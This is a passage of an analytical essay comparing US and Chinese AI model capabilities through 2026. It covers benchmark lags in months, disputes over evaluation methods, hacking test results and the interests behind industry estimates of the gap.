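Kimi K2.6 probably counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro under Epoch AI's 5% rule, because their scores differ by less than two points and each score is uncertain by several points. The lag is then counted from a later model. The average lag for the whole period is longer than the two months in the last row partly because the lag grows between releases.

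CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5 and took GPT-5's age as the lag, as in the first row. Counting from the first American model clearly ahead of V4 Pro would have given a shorter lag, but still at least two and a half months, because Opus 4.6, released in early February, was far ahead. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's best models, and the American line ran about eight months ahead of the Chinese one, so its figure doesn't depend entirely on GPT-5.

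Epoch AI's study covers the week Hassabis spoke, and its two averages, four months and six months, both fit his estimate reasonably well. They don't settle whether he was right, because he never said whether a Chinese model counts as having caught up if it is probably slightly worse than an American one.

### Does CAISI have a stake in the answer?

When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His statement makes the evaluation seem less neutral. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford called it industrial policy and "a political hit piece", though he makes uncensored open-weight models and so has a stake in the argument too. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, from the news site The Decoder, said of the 2026 evaluation that CAISI "likely has its own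 political agenda", and contrasted the widening gap CAISI reported with the steadier one on the Artificial Analysis index.

CAISI's published scores show little sign of bias towards American models. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 in one mathematics test and that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in three. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%, while the official scores are about 69% and 85%, according to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle and colleagues, 2026). Part of that difference comes from a different way of averaging, but CAISI's scores are lower for both American models. Lutnick's phrase "far behind" fits the hacking scores but not the knowledge tests. DeepSeek V3.1 was within a point of GPT-5 on one of those, MMLU-Pro.

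The cost comparisons are easier to dispute, because the result depends on which American model CAISI picks. In 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini, a smaller, cheaper model than GPT-5, which led on capability. Hartford objected that NIST had given no method for its claim that DeepSeek cost more per token. But NIST's claim was about the cost of reaching similar performance, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses.

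CAISI's 2026 selection rule excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, against $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the cheaper choice depends on how many input and output tokens a task uses.

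This comparison is useful to a buyer who wants V4 Pro's level of ability at the lowest price. It doesn't show how much someone would save by switching from GPT-5.5, and it includes only tasks that both models solved. But the result favoured DeepSeek, which is hard to explain if the centre was choosing its methods to make Chinese models look bad.

### Private tests and training for public ones

Hartford's most serious complaint was that CAISI relied partly on "secret benchmarks" that nobody else can reproduce. Outsiders can't check the PortBench scores or judge whether the benchmark's tasks suit American models. CAISI partly answers this objection by committing to its benchmarks before seeing the results. But it was less careful in presenting the results, because its chart contrasting them with DeepSeek's showed the tests on which V4 Pro trailed and left out the mathematics tests on which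 the model did well.

The case for keeping tests secret is that developers can train for public ones. The crudest way is to let the questions and answers into the training data. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a known test rises, or build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in such tasks, in which leading American labs pay very high prices for new training environments and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Lambert argues that if someone can build an environment that mirrors a test in the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs will be able to keep up on that test.

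Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus "slightly more on benchmarks" than American closed labs do, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to that alone, and considers their models strong.

Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the private benchmark WeirdML, and his colleagues compared open-weight and closed models on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones in *How far behind are open models?*, published in May 2026. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crossed each one. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight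 models gave much the same result from mid-2024 onwards.

Ihle and colleagues counted the months the same way for both groups, so the counting rule can't explain the difference. Training for public tests may not explain all of it either, and they point out several ways the private benchmarks could exaggerate the gap. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Evaluators send ARC-AGI's questions to American companies' own servers during testing, which creates some risk of a leak. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. CAISI avoided these hosting faults by running V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond.

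Private tests may also contain harder or stranger tasks. V4 Pro's score falls from 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini's falls by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%. Either both developers trained their models for the public test, or PortBench is harder for models at this level. Public tests can show large gaps too. V4 Pro's largest deficit to GPT-5.5 was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists as public.

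Hassabis's figure of six months is at the upper end of the lag that Ihle and colleagues found on public benchmarks, which are the better check if he meant the kinds of task that every lab prepares for. If he meant how well a model performs on unfamiliar work, the private benchmarks are the better check, and his figure looks two to four months too short. Their figures are for May, not January, but Kimi K2 Thinking's results against Claude Opus 4 suggest that the lag on some long, tool-using tasks was already more than six months when he spoke.

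## Did the gap narrow or widen during 2026?

The gap narrowed between January and July 2026. After that it shrank or grew with each major release, and in early December it was wider than it had been in October. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the backward-looking lag fell from nine months in the week of Hassabis's estimate to about five months when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. On one hacking test that month, leading American models still averaged more than twice Kimi K3's score.

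### The releases that moved the gap

Artificial Analysis tests most major models around their release, so its Intelligence Index is convenient for following the gap through the year. The table gives each model's score on the version of the index in use at the time.

| 2026 | Release | Score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (US) | no score | |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (China) | 54 | 6 points behind GPT-5.5 |
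| June | GLM-5.2 (China) | 51 | 9 points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (China) | 57 | 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 (US) | 61 | 4 points ahead of Kimi K3 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (US) | 66 | about 7 points ahead of Kimi K3 (estimate) |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 55 | 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (US) | 65 | 10 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

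The scores can't be compared from row to row because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. Kimi K2.6 had 54 points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), but only 44 by July. Kimi K3's score fell from 57 to 44 between July and October. The October version includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line engineering work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 12.6% on that test and 85.0% on an older version, 2.1. The gaps in the last column are easier to compare, though a point may not represent the same improvement in every version.

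### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI has not published a score for the model, but in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate a score of about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Kimi K2.6, released two weeks later, scored 151.60. The gap of about 9.4 points equals about eight months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year.

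Several American models had already passed the best Chinese one, so Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking lag, but it matters for the forward-looking lag. In July, scaling01 projected from the trend in Chinese scores that Chinese labs would reach Mythos Preview's level on 7 March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The trend for Moonshot alone gave a date of 23 December 2026. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of the model since 24 February, so counting from then would add six weeks to either lag.

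Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Opus 4.8 was less than a month old, so that would have meant almost no lag. Artificial Analysis found Opus 4.8 slightly ahead on GDPval-AA, which compares pairs of models on realistic professional tasks. Opus 4.8 had an Elo rating of 1,600 and GLM-5.2 had 1,514. By the usual Elo formula, a judge should prefer the American model's work about 62% of the time.

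Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. The headline was slightly exaggerated even on the index most favourable to Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored above Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, but below Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. Its lag was therefore between 1.2 months, counting from Fable 5's release, and 1.6 months, counting from Opus 4.8's.

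The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a longer lag. Using a preliminary score of 155.5, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models released in February and March, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI gave Kimi K3 a higher score of 157.33 in September, so the lag may be slightly shorter. Even 5.3 months is well below January's nine months.

### Why Kimi K3 looks closer on some skills

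The two indexes disagree partly because they reward different abilities. According to scaling01, agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July. The blogger considers it a measure of "everyday usefulness" and prefers Epoch AI's index for general capability, since that one takes the difficulty of each test into account. Kimi K3 was strongest on the kinds of work that Artificial Analysis weights most heavily:

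- On AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can automate tasks in business software, it came first with 53%.
- On AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects, it came second to Fable 5.
- On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scored 85%, against 89% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a week older.
- On FrontierMath it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

In July, the lag was zero on one skill and more than seven months on another. Training for public tests can't easily explain the AA-Briefcase result, since its tasks are private. Copying American models' outputs could still have helped with some skills more than others.

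The benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement favoured the model's strengths more heavily. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None tested hacking, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them.

The choice of index also affects forecasts. scaling01's extrapolation of both countries' trends showed that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's index.

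### The autumn releases

The day after Kimi K3's release, Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were building models that could restore some of their lead. Anthropic released the first, Claude Opus 5, within weeks, and The Decoder reported that it scored 61, against 57 for Kimi K3. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured.

Part of that jump came from a change to the index. In August, Artificial Analysis updated the models that grade some of its tests, and the scores of Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each risen by two points since July. If Kimi K3's score rose by the same amount, it was about seven points behind Fable 5.1, compared with three behind the leader in July. By 15 September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third place to ninth, according to an Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *As the world debates the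 risks of AI* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had released better models.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Franzen (2026) explained in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it was Kimi K3 with further training rather than a new model built from scratch. The further training raised its score from 44 to 55, according to Schock (2026) in *Aufholjagd*. The model ranked fourth, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

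Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* later listed the model that led at the start of September at only 50 points. If that score and Kimi K3.1 Pro's come from comparable versions of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed a model that led the world seven weeks earlier, so its lag was less than two months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a longer lag on a different scale, the Progress Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model.

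The three-point American lead at least tripled in six weeks. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 10 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 4 December, EconoTimes put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

The gap changed much less when measured in months. Opus 5.5 was already ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so Fable 5.2 could not change the date on which an American model first passed Kimi's level. The lag measured from that date grew only by the six weeks that had passed. Fable 5.2 did raise the level that Chinese labs have to reach, and how long that will take them is still unknown.

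### The choice of dates

The trend in these figures depends on the dates chosen. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index halved between 30 April and 23 October, from six points to three, but it more than doubled between mid-July and 1 September. Both comparisons use dates that fall just after a release that favoured one side.

Comparing similar moments is fairer. Just after Moonshot's major releases, the gap was six points in April, three in July and three in October. It peaked at nine points just before Kimi K3 came out and at 10 to 12 in early December. By this comparison, the gap narrowed between April and July but has not clearly narrowed since. Three Moonshot releases are a small sample, though, and the changes to the index add some uncertainty.

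A lag counted in months also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3's lag on Epoch AI's index was about five months on 16 July, and it would have grown to eight months by 23 October if no better Chinese model had come out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, so a better one probably arrived sooner. A long-run average, like Epoch AI's seven months, smooths out these jumps but responds slowly when the trend changes.

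### What Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage measures

The series from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, shows the steadiest narrowing. The performance gap between the top American and Chinese models averaged 10% to 15% over the 12 months before June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was 9% in May and 6% in June. It fell to about 3%, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. That article gives the starting point as 15% "earlier this year", which makes the fall look steeper than the 10% to 15% range does.

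The percentage describes a difference in test scores, not in time or how much work a model can do. ChinaTechNews.com links it to LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace the questions so that developers can't train on them. Neither report gives the formula, but the percentage most naturally means that the best Chinese score was about 3% lower than the best American one. If so, it is more meaningful than the 2.7% that Stanford HAI calculated from Arena ratings, because test scores, unlike Arena ratings, have a true zero.

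A gap of this kind tends to shrink as both models approach full marks, even when the weaker one isn't catching up in any useful sense. Suppose an American model answers 60% of questions correctly and a Chinese model answers 51%, which is 15% lower. If they improve to 90% and 87.3%, the gap falls to 3%. But the Chinese model goes from making about 22% more mistakes than the American one (49 per 100 questions against 40) to making 27% more (12.7 against 10), so it has fallen slightly further behind relative to the American model's mistakes.

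These scores are invented, and they don't show that Bloomberg Intelligence's series fell for this reason. Its analyst Robert Lea thought the Chinese gains were real and spread across several companies. In July he said Moonshot's success showed Z.ai's was "not a one-off". But a fall from 15% to 3% does not mean the lag in months shrank by four-fifths. The 3% figure also dates from the month Kimi K3 fell to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index.

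### Hacking tests

The largest American lead in these results is in cybersecurity. On 23 July, a week after Kimi K3 came out, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. They found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the most capable recent models on both tests they used (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact percentages for ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can develop attacks from known software flaws.

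| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Steps completed on a simulated company network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking only a month earlier. But it never achieved the most serious result that ExploitBench records, which the leading American models achieved on average on 20 of the 41 tasks. On the simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed the whole sequence in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

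The assessment was preliminary. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' scores reflect their full capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The simulated network had no active defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

UK AISI has also estimated the lag in months. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, researchers looked for the closed model that performed most like each new open-weight one and counted the time between their releases. They did this for two Chinese models:

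- GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. On the simulated network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

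UK AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models trail by four to seven months. It had estimated six to ten months from its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do.

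A lag of four to seven months is consistent with ExploitBench scores less than half as high because American models improved sharply in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest gains UK AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, and the lag is counted back to those models, so it doesn't reflect the leader's progress since then. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April gains. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released more than three months after Mythos Preview, was still far below the leading American scores at its release.

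A Chinese model did better on a different test in October, when an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second in the world on Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity index, completing 57% of the tasks, as 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. That suggests progress since July, but safeguards may have affected the ranking. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 for its main index, it left on a system that passes requests flagged as unsafe to an older Claude model. If it tested American models the same way on hacking tasks, their scores would understate their ability. UK AISI and CAISI avoided that problem in July, but they have not published comparable results for the autumn models.

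### The forecast of nine months

On 27 November, Tom's Hardware published Ahmed's news analysis *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which included a forecast that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The article attributes this risk to US export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing, and efforts by American labs to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

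Reuters had reported delays at two of the leading Chinese labs the day before. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on the use of overseas data centres could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects a gap of a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Constantin (2026) calculates in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that this would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027.

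Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, argues in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) that the gap could widen over the next two years as American companies adopt more powerful Nvidia chips. Tencent, another large Chinese developer, had also announced a delay to its next model.

Delays like these could produce a nine-month lag just because time passes. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind on 23 October, as the Progress Index figure implies. If no Chinese lab releases a better model, the lag will reach nine months in late April 2027, however fast American models improve.

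That would require every Chinese lab to go six months without an advance, which did not happen between January and October 2026. A lab can also improve without a new flagship, as Moonshot did in October when it gained 11 points by training an existing model further. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times that size. A nine-month gap is therefore plausible if the restrictions hold and several labs slip at once, but it looks more like a bad case than the most likely one.

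A nine-month gap would put the Chinese labs back where they were on Epoch AI's index when Hassabis gave his estimate. It would hardly differ from the gap on the private benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues studied, where open-weight models were already eight to ten months behind in May.

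## Do other people in the industry give the same estimate?

Most people who have estimated the gap put it between three and nine months, so Hassabis's estimate of six months was typical. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the same figure at a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, saying that the American lead "nets out to probably somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, has given two ranges that meet at six months.

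Others avoid a precise number. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) puts American models "at least several months ahead". Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, estimated the lag at "several months or more".

| Date | Speaker | Estimate | What it refers to | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and June 2025 | David Sacks, White House | 3 to 6 months | Models | Opposes strict AI regulation |
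| 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "nanoseconds" | Unclear: AI, chips or both | Wants to sell chips in China |
| December 2025 | Jensen Huang | "generations" | Chips | As above |
| 10 January 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | Gap "might still be widening" | Models | Sells competing models |
| 10 January 2026 | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20% chance at most | A Chinese company leading in 3 to 5 years | Employer sells competing models |
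| 10 January 2026 | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "quite high" chance | As above | Employer sells competing models |
| 21 January 2026 | Donald Trump | US ahead "by a lot" | AI in general | Takes credit for US policy |
| April 2026 | Kyle Chan | Several months or more | Models | No evident commercial stake |
| April 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Up to 12 months | Time China needs to match Mythos | Sells models, supports export controls |
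| May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months | Models | As above |
| 2026 | David Sacks, after leaving his post | 6 to 9 months | AI in general | Opposes strict AI regulation |
| 5 October 2026 | Jake Sullivan | About 6 months | Frontier AI | Served in a government that tightened chip controls |
| 5 October 2026 | Ylli Bajraktari, Special Competitive Studies Project | Increasingly "neck and neck" | Frontier AI | Runs a think tank on US competitiveness |

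OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is missing from the table for want of a dated figure.

### How Sacks's range changed

Sacks is the only one of these speakers who explained his number by naming two models. In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, he said R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, "which came out about four months ago", and put the American lead at three to six months. Fox News reported the remark in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. The four months are correct if counted from the September 2024 release of o1-preview, an early version. OpenAI released the full o1 in December, and counting from that date would have given a lead of less than two months.

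He repeated the range at an Amazon event in Washington that June and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, Reuters). The White House then clarified that he had meant models. It said Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

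Market Briefs reports that in 2026, after leaving the job, he told the television host Larry Kudlow that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China". He was arguing against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would vet models slowly, as the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. His estimate had gone up by three months, though his conclusion hadn't changed. He would have had no reason to raise it if he were picking figures purely to make the race look close. The new range includes the eight months that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

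Trump was much more confident of the US lead than his adviser Sacks. On 21 January 2026, the day after Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg, Trump said in Davos that the US was leading China "by a lot". Experts told PolitiFact, which checked the claim, that China was just months behind. PolitiFact also cited Sacks's figure from the previous June. In September Trump again said that the US was ahead, while playing down calls for his administration to slow AI development, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

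### What did Huang mean by "nanoseconds"?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the shortest estimate, though it is obviously not literal. On the BG2 podcast in 2025, he mocked the idea that China was two or three years behind. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said, as quoted in Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*. "And so we've got to go compete."

Windows Central took Jensen Huang's "nanoseconds" remark to be about China's AI, while PC Gamer took it to cover both AI and chipmaking. His line about competing fits chips better, since Nvidia's Chinese competitors are chipmakers. But he later used "nanoseconds" for AI in general. In November 2025 he said that China was "going to win the AI race", then issued a statement saying it was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Combs (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, points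 out that Huang had just failed to persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell its powerful Blackwell chips to China. Nolan (2025) also notes that he might have a vested interest.

A month later Huang said Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in chip technology, though he warned against assuming that China can't manufacture (Fortune, 2025). He contradicted himself if his "nanoseconds" remark was about chips. If it was about models, the two statements are compatible, but "nanoseconds" is a figure of speech and can't be checked.

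Jensen Huang gave no number in his most recent comment on Chinese models. On 21 July 2026, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he called them "excellent" in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) and said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. That put him at odds with two Nvidia customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Axios lists among the labs lobbying Washington to shut Chinese models out. His position probably still helped Nvidia, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model needs chips to run it.

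### What Chinese insiders said in the same month

On 10 January 2026, six days before CNBC published its interview with Hassabis, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of what the speakers said.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, told the audience that China's success with open-weight models might mislead some people into thinking Chinese models had overtaken American ones. He said "our gap might still be widening", because most American models are closed. Epoch AI's scores support his claim for that date, since the best Chinese score had been stalled since July 2025. It was surprising that he said this in public, because Zhipu had only just listed its shares.

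Later a moderator, Li Guangmi, asked a panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question" and gave a number only when pressed. He said 20%, which he described as "already very optimistic".

Reports of his answer vary slightly. Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", which is a trivial difference. Business Today (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, gives under 20% as the odds of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". That is a narrower event than the one Li asked about, because a Chinese company could also take the lead by using known methods better than anyone else.

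Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expected something like that. He called the probability "actually quite high", because Chinese companies reproduce a discovery very quickly and often improve on it, as they had with electric vehicles. He also listed obstacles, including access to chipmaking machines and a shortage of people willing to take big risks. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) nevertheless grouped Tencent with Alibaba and Zhipu as warning that China had "only a slim chance of catching up", which matches Lin's view but is the opposite of Yao's.

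None of these answers can be converted into months. Lin's 20% chance of a Chinese leader means he thought the Americans were more likely to stay ahead, but he could have believed that whether the gap was two months or twelve. Yao came closest to giving a duration. He said that once somebody has proved that a method like pretraining works, Chinese researchers are confident they can work it out "within a few months or some period of time". Hassabis similarly described China as a fast follower.

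### Does a speaker's interest predict the number?

A speaker's interests predict the policy they recommend much better than they predict their estimate of the US lead. Sacks concluded from a short lead that the US shouldn't regulate much, while Huang concluded from it that American companies should compete in China. Anthropic concluded that Washington should tighten export controls and stop Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs. It thought these measures could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

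So the claim that the race was close was useful to people who disagreed about nearly everything else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how widely American technology companies have used it. For example, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed an advertisement to Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War". If most American speakers gain from making the lead sound small, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different biases.

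Anthropic sells models, so it benefits if customers think its models are far ahead of cheaper Chinese ones. But to argue for tighter export controls, it has to show both that the controls have worked and that the lead is in danger. In its May paper, it argued both, calling the controls "incredibly successful" and saying that Chinese labs were close partly because of loopholes. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that by July the company was saying Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap.

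It's hard to see what size of gap would count against this argument, since a wide one would show the controls working and a narrow one would show that they need tightening. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. In September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times went further and attributed Amodei's warnings about China to commercial interests, in an article carried as People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), though Beijing has an obvious interest in seeing the controls lifted. Whatever the merits of the argument, "at least several months" was a modest figure that fits nearly every measurement published that spring.

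Tang and Lin most clearly spoke against their own interest, since both worked for companies that sell models and were gloomier than a salesperson would be. Their pessimism may have helped them ask for support. Tang suggested that the government could help improve conditions for researchers, and Li closed the panel by calling for more compute and capital. But telling investors that the gap might be widening is a risky way to ask for help, so I give their remarks more weight than Huang's.

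Sullivan's case is less clear. He attributes the lead largely to America's access to advanced chips, and the administration he served in tightened controls on those chips. A longer lead would have made that policy look better, but his estimate was the usual six months.

### How much of the disagreement is about what to measure?

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates describe different things. The White House's one to two years and Huang's "generations" refer to chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, which matters more than a few months of research. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a lead it hopes for, not one it observed.

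Two more figures are forecasts. Amodei predicted in April 2026 that China would match Anthropic's Mythos within 12 months, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a weak source because it is AI-generated. His prediction is close to scaling01's projection of 11 months. Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground* reports that Sacks warned before Trump's 2026 trip to China that Chinese models could have advanced hacking abilities within six months. Both forecasts concern how long Chinese models will take to reach a capability, so neither conflicts with a shorter or longer estimate of how long they took to match earlier Western models.

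With those set aside, the numerical estimates of the current gap range from three to nine months, no wider than the spread among the published measurements. Unreleased models account for some of the remaining difference. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap in spring 2026 at under two months without Mythos and about six months with Mythos included, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 soon after finishing it.

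Some of the remaining differences come from when people gave their views. Tang thought in January that the gap might be widening, Anthropic thought in July that it was closing fast, and Epoch AI's index supports both views for those dates. Other differences are partly a matter of wording. Bajraktari said "neck and neck" while sharing a stage with Sullivan, but agreed with him that the US was still ahead on frontier models. ABC News reported that in September Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the gap "narrow and fragile", which would fit either man's description.

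Trump's claim that the US is ahead "by a lot" is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. It's defensible for chips, but measurements of models from that month support it only if nine months counts as a lot.

The latest statements, from the end of 2026, are mostly about whether the lead is long enough to allow a slowdown for safety, which people can dispute even if they agree on its length. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice the American lead. He returned to the subject on 30 November, and a day later Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and that the lead was "nowhere near that long".

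Better measurements of today's models also wouldn't settle Lin and Yao's disagreement about who will lead in three to five years. Even then, their question may not have a clear answer. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the top American labs on every measure. Several could each lead in a different area. ByteDance, for example, has become one of the strongest companies in AI video.

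## Was the reaction to DeepSeek R1 an overreaction?

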